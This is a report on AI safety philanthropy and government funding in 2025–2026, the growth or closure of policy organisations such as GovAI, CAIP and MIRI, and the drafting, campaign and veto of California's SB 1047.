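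Resolution and Redwood do technical research. Their grants total $230 million, more than the technical team gave in all of 2025, but the comparison overstates 2026 funding because the grants cover more than one year of work. Redwood's grant comes to at least $35 million a year and Epoch's to about $23 million. Epoch is a borderline case because both researchers and officials use its data and forecasts.

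The technical share for 2026 is still unknown. If the year's total reaches $1 billion, keeping the share at 45% would take $450 million in technical grants, and the grants to Resolution and Redwood make up about half of that. None of the large grants the funder named went to a policy group, but it chose these examples for a public update, and they may not represent the whole year.

Some of the money behind this growth came from the AI boom. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures with his wife Cari Tuna, transferred his stake in Anthropic to his charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The stake was reportedly worth about $500 million. That year, Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the 2024 amount, though this covered all its causes.

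### A new policy team in Washington

Coefficient Giving was also building up its policy staff. In July 2026 it announced that Caleb Watney had become its first managing director of public policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science, immigration and AI policy. Coefficient Giving had supported the institute from early on.

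Watney took over US AI policy from Muehlhauser, whose team became "AI Governance & International Policy". Muehlhauser's team may still make some US grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually handle all of them.

Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* sought several grantmakers for the new team, each of whom would allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Five people allocating $20 million each would distribute $100 million a year, compared with the roughly $140 million that the whole governance team distributed in 2025. The new team was still recruiting in August, so most of its effect will probably come after 2026.

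At least two of the new staff, Watney and Zachary Atran, came from other policy jobs, so their appointments took no one away from technical research. Atran, who joined in March 2026, had advised Congressman Ted Lieu and before that worked on policy at TechNet, a technology industry group, according to Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran*.

Watney also oversees government relations and an economic growth fund that supports work on housing and science. A single future total for "public policy" could therefore include a lot of spending unrelated to AI safety.

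### The other philanthropic funders

By the summer 2026 digest's count, Coefficient Giving provided $400 million of the roughly $554 million in 2025 funding, or about 72%. Its mix of grants therefore largely determined the mix for the whole field. The digest's figures for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to 56%, so the other funders' choices will matter more.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure | Stated purposes |
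|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Extrapolated from January to June | Includes US policy advocacy and AI hardware |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | The compiler's estimate | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The funder's plan | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $20–40M | The funder's plan | Mostly reducing extinction risk from AI |
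| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | The compiler's estimate | Academic research |

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, reported directing over $50 million in 2025, including money for work on nuclear weapons. It named US policy advocacy as one of the underfunded areas its AI team had supported, and in mid-2026 it was advertising for a grantmaker in Washington to lead its work on US AI policy. The $350 million forecast assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first, but one or two very large gifts could easily make that assumption wrong.

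The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. His stated priorities lean toward policy and include liability laws, certification of data centres, and speed limits and off-switches for AI. He also wants to fund technical work such as hardware controls. The fund made 89 grants in 2025, but the digest does not break them down by purpose.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become one of the largest new funders. By summer 2026 it had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give away $1 billion that year across all its causes, including life sciences and the economic effects of AI. The $250 million in the table is a guess at how much of that will go to work related to AI safety. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, also supports animal welfare, so its planned $100 million may not all go to AI.

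Grants from the other large funders could outweigh technical safety's narrow lead at Coefficient Giving in 2025. Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $125 million. Assuming all of Schmidt's $10 million went to technical research, policy would need about 61% of that $125 million to match technical safety's overall total. Longview and Tallinn have both said they are interested in policy, so that share is quite possible.

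The digest has no entry for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also gives grants, so it probably understates the size of the policy side. Counting only the institute's grants would still miss what it spends on its own campaigns. Foundations outside the catastrophic-risk field also pay for AI policy work. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists money for groups that press technology companies on economic fairness and help communities influence how AI is used. These grants have little to do with preventing catastrophes.

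The funders' totals also overlap. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants itself, and Lightcone Commons, a new fund, gets part of its money from Tallinn and Moskovitz. If a donor gives $5 million to an intermediary that passes it on to a research group, the donor and the intermediary may both report the same $5 million. The safest way to avoid double counting is to count money only when it reaches the organisation that does the work, but few funders publish enough detail for that. These totals exclude personal donations to election campaigns.

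### Government money and private investment

Government funding appears to lean toward technical work. In an unofficial tally through June 2026, the largest sums are $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. Canada follows with $36.5 million, the US National Science Foundation with $20 million, and Australia with $19.7 million. The amounts are cumulative, and some of the British money dates from 2023, so they do not show annual budgets for 2024 to 2026.

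The compiler classified the British institute's money as field-building. If its spending followed the two-to-one staff split in McAleese's census, about $106 million would count as technical and $53 million as policy. If its evaluations were counted as policy work, nearly all of the money would be policy spending.

The compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is probably wrong, because the tally captures public money much more fully. Governments announce their programmes publicly, while many philanthropic grants appear late or never. The tally also lists individual grants, not funders' overall totals. It includes only about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025.

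By the same tally, investors have also put about $268 million into AI safety start-ups. Many of these companies work on interpretability, security or evaluations, so including this money would add considerably to the technical total. But investors expect a return, and a company that begins with safety research may end up selling products that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

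## Policy organisations that grew, changed purpose or closed

In 2025 GovAI, the governance research centre, increased its full-time staff from about 30 to 40. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, ran out of money and closed that year. A funding total for "policy" could include both, so it helps to examine where each organisation's staff and money came from.

### GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

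GovAI grew quickly by most measures in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but its programme of one-year research posts stayed about the same size.

| GovAI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 30 | 40 | 33% |
| Research team | 11 | 17 | 55% |
| Three-month fellows | 36 | 81 | 125% |
| Fellowship applications | 9,700 | 18,000 | 86% |
| Spending | about $6M | $11.9M | almost 100% |

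The 2024 figures for fellows and spending are calculated from GovAI's published growth rates. Its director says it had 74 fellows in 2025, which would mean the number of fellows grew somewhat more slowly than the published rate.

GovAI's spending grew about three times as fast as its staff. About a fifth of spending, or $2.4 million, went on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out a new London office. GovAI also pays its fellows, and 81 people working three months each is equivalent to about 20 people working full-time for a year. 2025 was also its first full year as an independent organisation, so the 2024 accounts may leave out some of that year's costs.

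Much of GovAI's effect on the size of the field comes through people who go on to work at other organisations. About 60% of its former fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. If the same share of the 2025 group does, nearly 50 of them will work in the field, more people than GovAI employs. Some would surely have found such jobs anyway, since GovAI chose them from 18,000 applications.

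Some of this growth has little to do with catastrophic risk. Besides work on biological weapons and company safety policies, GovAI studied how AI affects lawyers' productivity and whether data centres cost less to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. A strict count of AI safety work would exclude some of this research.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a think tank that works on standards, computing hardware and international agreements. In April 2025 it received a two-year grant of $11.5 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025). It had already received a grant in April 2024, so the new money kept an existing group going and probably let it expand.

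The grant comes to about $5.8 million a year. GovAI spent roughly $300,000 per full-time employee in 2025, and the Center for AI Policy needed about $160,000. At those rates, the grant alone could support 19 to 36 people. McAleese's 2025 census did not include the institute, and adding that many people would raise his non-technical total by 4% to 7%.

### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023. They wanted Congress to require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and to let a government office block unsafe ones. Most of the volunteers left after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter. It had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year and reached ten in January 2025, according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe.

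Most of CAIP's senior staff were new to AI safety. The three people who handled relations with Congress had worked for politicians, a drone delivery company and trade associations for telecommunications and emergency services. One policy analyst had studied interpretability at MIT and Berkeley, and two other employees had worked for AI safety groups. CAIP's growth therefore took very little away from technical research.

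Money was easy to find in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to find and recruit an employee, but one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary.

In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. In May it had $150,000 left, just over a month's costs, and needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its team. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and six other funders had turned it down. Green-Lowe wrote that none of them offered specific criticism. Some preferred other projects or no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

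He appealed to individual donors, but they did not give enough. Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last regular issue of CAIP's newsletter, that the group was closing for lack of money.

By then CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe said three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills. None of those bills passed. He did not name the offices, so outsiders can't check how much the changes mattered.

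A former employee later gave a less flattering account of the closure, saying that CAIP had hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs, that its staff disagreed about strategy, and that two founding members left early. People who knew the funders told this employee that CAIP's own failings had mattered more than any general dislike of lobbying. That claim is second-hand, but Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in blaming the funders.

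The timing also suggests that funders had not given up on policy. A month before Green-Lowe's appeal, Open Philanthropy had recommended the $11.5 million for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, enough to cover CAIP's minimum budget for seven years. It had also recommended a large grant to a lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which built perhaps the biggest Washington team working on AI safety.

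Other campaigners stayed small or relied on volunteers. McAleese's census lists seven people at Encode AI, which lobbies state legislatures and Congress. PauseAI US, which wants a global treaty against building AI as capable as humans, has more than 15 local groups whose members contact their representatives. A count of full-time staff will miss most of this volunteer work.

### How MIRI moved from research to policy

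The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, began in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky then decided that such a system would not automatically be good, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making it safe. It concentrated on mathematical research from 2013, then on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017, which its leaders judged in 2020 to have largely failed.

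In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in a strategy update that the organisation would prioritise policy and communications over research (MIRI, 2024).

One reason was that technical research was too slow. Bourgon thought the field was very unlikely to learn how to control smarter-than-human AI before someone built it, and he expected human extinction to follow. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. A poll of most MIRI researchers in late 2023 gave a median estimate of nine years until human-level AI.

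The other was that people outside the field had begun to listen. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had drawn a large and mostly reasonable response. The heads of several AI companies had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum, majority leader Chuck Schumer asked attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

MIRI therefore sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not agree yet, they could at least prepare an "off switch", the laws and technology needed to stop a dangerous project later. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," Bourgon wrote, but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him.

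In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI called public communication and policy change its "new top priority". In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024) said the aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

### The objections

Because Bourgon's case rests on a comparison, a critic could attack it by being more hopeful about research or less hopeful about politics.

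One reader on the forum LessWrong was more hopeful about research and thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader compared this to physics, where researchers spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they did not need it, and progress then came suddenly. The reader wanted more people to develop their own approaches and worried about a growing push toward policy.

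MIRI also posted the update on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter called the change "probably a net negative", predicting that MIRI would win little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research. Most replies there supported MIRI, although one supporter wondered whether staff hired for their technical ability could do such different work.

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired to manage its research, added a dissent to Bourgon's post. She accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better suited to research in the long run. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and wanted arguments aimed at government scientists and AI companies instead of the general public. She did not expect much success with regulation in the next one to three years.

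Her forecast has held up fairly well against MIRI's own goal, since no agreement to halt AI development exists. It looks worse against a lower standard, because California and New York passed safety laws within two years of her comment. MIRI also did some of what she wanted by setting up a technical governance team, which by mid-2024 had commented on draft federal guidance for managing AI risks and on a proposal by four senators.

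There is little sign that MIRI's change discouraged technical researchers in general. McAleese counted 107 people working at technical organisations founded in 2024 and 2025, and Coefficient Giving's technical funding more than tripled in 2025. The warning may still apply to the kind of mathematical research MIRI had sponsored.

### What happened to MIRI's researchers

At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which studied how to describe the goals and reasoning of intelligent systems mathematically. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had set up the team but no longer expected useful results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new subject, or making it a separate group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided on a full separation.

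One of the researchers, Abram Demski, described the effect in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). By August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding yet. The decision and then the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. He still intended to return to his research.

One LessWrong reader had drafted an open letter against the split, but after talking to the team decided that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise money and choose their own subjects. The reader was trying to help them set one up. Another reader thought the split might help the researchers win grants from donors who disliked MIRI's politics.

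A third reader thought MIRI's position was contradictory, because a pause in AI development is useful only if someone uses the extra time to solve the problem, and MIRI was dropping the people working on it. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders had too little hope for the kind those people were doing.

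ALTER (2024), an Israeli group, reported that its American sister project had hired two researchers in mathematical AI safety as MIRI moved away from the subject. ALTER did not say whether either had come from MIRI.

### What MIRI moved

MIRI is the clearest case of policy work replacing technical research, and its budget is the best evidence. Its annual spending between 2019 and 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020 (MIRI, 2024). It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. Even with new communications and technical governance teams, it expected to spend less in 2025 than it had in 2020.

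Much of MIRI's money had probably come from people who wanted to support research. MIRI had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019 and was still funded partly by large gifts from 2020 and 2021. It expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, and it did not know how many of its past donors would also fund policy work.

Staff mostly did not move into policy work when the money did. MIRI hired new people for communications and technical governance, while its Agent Foundations researchers left to work independently. The technical field lost an employer but kept at least some of the researchers. McAleese's census recorded the end of MIRI's technical work but could easily have missed someone like Demski, who continued his research alone.

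The move to policy also can't explain the whole decline in MIRI's research. The institute began cutting its alignment programme in late 2020 and 2021, but turned to communications and governance only in 2023. In between, its leaders were still looking for a plan they believed in.

MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", a member of its communications team said in reply to a forum user. Its budget was also small for the field. Coefficient Giving added $111 million to its technical safety grants in 2025, about 20 times MIRI's entire budget for 2024.

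### FAR.AI adds a governance team

FAR.AI, a technical research group founded in 2022, took on policy work while continuing its research. It received over $30 million in funding commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

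Some of the money was for a new technical governance division. Its staff would look for ways to verify AI developers' safety claims, and would work with officials and think tanks in Britain, the United States and the European Union. FAR.AI also planned more workshops and a fellowship for at least 20 people a year.

If 5 of FAR.AI's 15 new researchers joined the governance division, the rest of the research staff would still grow from 15 to 25, or by two thirds. Describing FAR.AI as another technical group moving into policy would then be incomplete, because it would be doing more technical research as well as more policy work. The governance team might also count as technical.

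These were plans as of January 2026, and the $30 million may cover several years. Still, a technical group expected to double its research staff in one year, while GovAI, which grew by 55% in 2025, hoped to grow by another 25% to 50% in 2026.

### Why policy groups can grow quickly

Policy groups need very little equipment, whereas technical researchers who train or test large AI models have to pay for computing power. CAIP spent almost all of its budget on salaries and health insurance, with about 3% going to events and about 2% each to office space and other administration. This helps explain how it grew from four volunteers to ten employees in a year and a half.

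Low costs don't guarantee growth, though. MIRI's Agent Foundations team did mathematics, which is also cheap, but it stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 because MIRI didn't try to expand it. FAR.AI's plans show that a technical group can grow very fast too if donors will pay.

Officials also want policy groups' help. GovAI reported more requests for advice from governments and AI companies in 2025. Several congressional offices asked CAIP for proposals to include in defence and budget bills, and it sent them fifteen. But the offices did not pay for this advice. A policy group can hire staff to meet such demand only if a donor values the work enough to fund it. CAIP closed while it was still following up on its proposals.

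New donors probably made the most difference. They let CAIP hire as fast as it could find people in 2024, and it closed in 2025 for lack of them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was safer because one funder had committed money for two years. A group that depends on quick one-year gifts can grow just as fast, but it can be forced to close by one bad year of fundraising.

### What holds them back

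Under US tax law, a 501(c)(3), the usual form of charity, can do only a limited amount of lobbying, but its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction, and many foundations can't easily give to it.

CAIP chose the second form and had trouble raising money. It tried to set up a 501(c)(3) partner, which a private donor had pledged to support, but delays at the tax authority held up the gift. MIRI, a 501(c)(3), could accept deductible donations, but its staff said its status limited what they could do in Washington. Research and general advice mostly fall outside the lobbying limits, which makes groups like GovAI easier to fund.

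Funders are also more cautious about lobbying than about research. A clumsy campaign can do more harm than wasting money on a weak paper, because it can turn one party against AI safety or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades. By one rough estimate from 2025, about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million a year, went to direct lobbying and similar advocacy, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. By another, AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. If these figures are even roughly right, most of the growth in policy work has been in research, advice and training.

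Two readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested further reasons for funders' caution. One, who worked in government relations, thought press coverage linking advocacy groups to their wealthy backers might have frightened donors. The other suspected, but was not confident, that funders with ties to AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down. Neither had direct evidence about why funders refused CAIP.

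Experienced staff are also scarce. When CAIP offered lower salaries in 2024, the candidates had what Green-Lowe called "serious and obvious problems". MIRI had plenty of money in 2024, but hiring and training took up much of the year, and it spent less than it had planned.

GovAI's 18,000 applications are consistent with this shortage, because they were for three-month fellowships and CAIP was looking for people who had already spent years in Congress. GovAI has noticed the shortage too. For summer 2026, it planned a new fellowship track for people with experience in communications, advocacy or management in other fields, who would spend three months learning about AI governance.

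## California's SB 1047: the campaign and the veto of 2024

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The campaign for the bill was the AI safety field's first big fight over a state law. One of the three groups sponsoring the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was little more than a year old and had four employees.

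### Models and harms the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered new versions of those models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the two computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a model that was cheap to train, however dangerous it proved to be.

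The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious crime for a human
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

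A harm counted only if the model caused it or "materially enabled" it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for a model that repeated material from public textbooks.

### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely. The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and show the state attorney general the full version on request.

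The bill would have required the developer to assess whether the model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would have barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting autonomously, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

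The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off. The rule would have applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules, and employees could ask a court to stop retaliation against whistleblowers. The bill gave victims no new right to sue but preserved their rights under other laws. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. A court could also award damages, which would probably have been far larger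 than the penalty after a catastrophe.

### What the August amendments removed

The first versions of the bill were stricter. In April the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before they began training (CalChamber, 2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between early June and 22 August.

The August amendments made the largest concessions to industry. Earlier versions would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The final bill had only a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* explains. Wiener also dropped the threat of perjury charges for developers who lied to the state about safety. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, rather than give "reasonable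 assurance" that it would not happen.

The attorney general also lost the power to seek civil penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat, though the state could still ask a court to order a developer to comply. The bill kept its requirements for a shutdown capability, audits and incident reports.

### Sponsors and supporters

In California, a bill's "sponsors" include outside groups that help write it and campaign for it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based largely on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, describes how the three came together. Wiener had become interested in AI partly through "A.I. salons", evening discussions in San Francisco among researchers, entrepreneurs and activists.

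Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who founded the Center for AI Safety, is president of its lobbying counterpart, the Action Fund. Encode Justice, now Encode AI, was a youth organisation that teenagers had started about four years earlier. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, had little connection with the AI safety field. It wanted a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups, and Wiener's bill included a plan for one, CalCompute.

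Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI. According to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), Kokotajlo thought employees of AI companies were in the best position to guard against disaster. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers, and its whistleblower rules also covered models below the size threshold.

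### The opponents

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, ran the most visible campaign against the bill, which included a website with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, organised a letter from founders saying that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Wiener called this claim "categorically false". The perjury clause, the closest the bill came to a criminal penalty, applied to lying rather than to failing to anticipate misuse, and the August amendments removed it.

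Both firms said they were defending small companies against a bill that would help the market leaders. This was hard to reconcile with the $100 million threshold, or with opposition to the bill from market leaders Google, Meta and OpenAI. Transformer found that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to a trade group that did, though members don't always share their trade group's views.

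In an August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also argued more broadly that the bill would discourage investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The Verge reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told Wiener the bill would slow progress and that the federal government should regulate AI instead. The California Chamber of Commerce also preferred federal rules. It later complained in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) that the bill would have made developers "guarantee" that their models never caused certain harms. This overstates the final text, which required reasonable care.

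Developers of open-source AI, who publish their models for anyone to download and change, worried most about the shutdown requirement. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that this "kill switch" would ruin the open-source community. But the final bill required developers to shut down only the models and copies they still controlled. In June, a California State Assembly committee analysis had already said that downloaded open-source models would contain no permanent kill switch.

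Open-source developers had a better objection to the rules on modified copies. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that altered versions of their models, including some altered by other people, would not cause critical harm. Anyone who downloads a model can try to strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the only way to take reasonable care might have been to withhold its weights. Supporters would say that such a model should stay unpublished, but Meta had good reason to object because its AI strategy relied on open models.

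Some of the opposition came from Wiener's own party in Congress. A group of members cited Li's article in a letter against the bill, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi cited it in a statement opposing the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that after the veto, Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", to dominate. But almost no small company or university could have afforded to train a covered model. The veto also ended the bill's plan for CalCompute, which would have served academics and start-ups if the state had funded it.

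### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic declined to support the earlier version and asked for changes, many of which Wiener accepted in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

Astral Codex Ten counts Amodei's letter as support for the bill, though the letter also set out the bill's drawbacks. It still undercut the claim that no frontier developer could accept the bill. Musk's company xAI supported the bill, while the other large companies stayed opposed, although some toned down their criticism after the amendments.

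### The votes and the polls

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine even though the amended bill was weaker. Astral Codex Ten gives the August totals as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, but FastDemocracy's roll call also lists 48 Assembly votes in favour.

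Polls also found majority support for the bill, but the size of the majority depended on the question. One poll found 77% support. Opponents released another with wording so hostile that supporters proposed that the two sides write a fair question together. With the agreed wording, Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%. Few respondents can have known its details, so the polls are better evidence of a general wish for AI regulation than of support for this bill.

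### Newsom's reasons and the replies

Newsom objected mainly to the size threshold. In his letter to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security".

Astral Codex Ten replied that nobody in the debate had wanted the bill to cover small models. Opponents had demanded that it exempt them, and supporters had gladly agreed. Vetoing the bill for covering too little also left every model uncovered. This is a fair criticism of the veto, but it does not address Newsom's point about risk. The state agency could lower the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, so it could not have extended the law to cheaper models with dangerous capabilities.

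Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model. It held large models to the same strict standards whether they performed basic tasks, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. One of Astral Codex Ten's sources took this to mean that the state should regulate applications instead, so that a company selling a legal assistant would be responsible for its safety. That might work for a law firm's software, but the people who wrote the bill were worried about terrorists, who would not comply with rules on applications. For this kind of misuse, the developer is one of the few parties a state can regulate before the harm happens.

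Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and flexible enough to keep up with the technology. The bill had some of this flexibility. It told a state agency to revise the computing thresholds and issue new guidance every year, consistent with advice from federal standards bodies, and it left most details of safety testing to developers. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarized most of the required safeguards as having a policy, telling the state what it was, and following it.

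His last concern was that the bill might hold back innovation. Supporters pointed to the stock market, where Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of any loss investors expected the bill to cause. If they had expected a 3% loss, prices would have risen by 1%, which is easy to miss among ordinary daily movements. OpenAI, Anthropic and most start-ups were privately owned, so this test could not detect harm to them. The result still counts against the more extreme predictions that the bill would wreck the industry.

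Newsom rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He also asked experts, including Li, to advise the state, and their report contributed to SB 53, a narrower law passed in 2025.

Some supporters did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. Astral Codex Ten suggested he had listened to wealthy technology investors, among them Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him defeat the 2021 recall. The post has no direct evidence that this affected the veto.

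### What the two sides spent

The Action Fund's income rose from $719,000 in 2023 to $3.6 million in 2024, and its spending rose from $139,000 to $2.4 million, according to a copy of its tax return on Siviq. Most of the $2.4 million went to outside firms.

| Action Fund spending in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay and benefits | $570,000 | 24% |
| Outside lobbyists | $501,000 | 21% |
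| Lawyers | $477,000 | 20% |
| Other hired services | $765,000 | 32% |
| Everything else | $81,000 | 3% |
| Total | $2,395,000 | 100% |

The fund paid outside firms about three times as much as its own staff, so a headcount greatly understates the size of its campaign. It also worked on federal policy, and its return does not list that spending separately. The fund spent at most $2.4 million on SB 1047 in 2024, and probably much less. Coefficient Giving committed $46 million to $50 million to technical safety research in the same year, roughly 20 times that maximum.

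The other two sponsors' spending on the bill is harder to establish. McAleese's census lists seven people at Encode AI. Even if all seven had worked there in 2024, and they and the fund's four employees had spent the whole year on SB 1047, that would be 11 people, or about 3% of the field's non-technical staff at the end of 2023.

The opponents had far more money available, but California's records do not show how much of it they used against this bill, because organisations have to report only their total lobbying spending for the quarter. Companies and other groups spent nearly $168 million on lobbying the state between July and September 2024, a quarterly record, according to CalMatters (2024). Google spent the most, $10.7 million.

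About $9.75 million of Google's record spending went to two associations that campaigned against bills to make technology companies pay for journalism, so the total is a poor measure of what Google spent against SB 1047. That left about $950,000 for everything else, and Google reported lobbying on more than 30 bills, although SB 1047 was one of its priorities (LAist). Even if all of the remainder had gone to SB 1047, it would have been less than twice what the Action Fund paid its outside lobbyists over the whole year.

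Google was one of several opponents. Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations also campaigned against the bill, but the state totals don't show separately what they spent on it. The opponents very probably outspent the sponsors, but these records don't show by how much.

### Who was new to politics

The Action Fund dated only from July 2023 and was still in its early stages, according to its tax return for that year (Intellispect, *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc*). Encode was a few years older. Economic Security California Action had campaigned on other economic issues, and Google and the Chamber of Commerce were experienced lobbyists.

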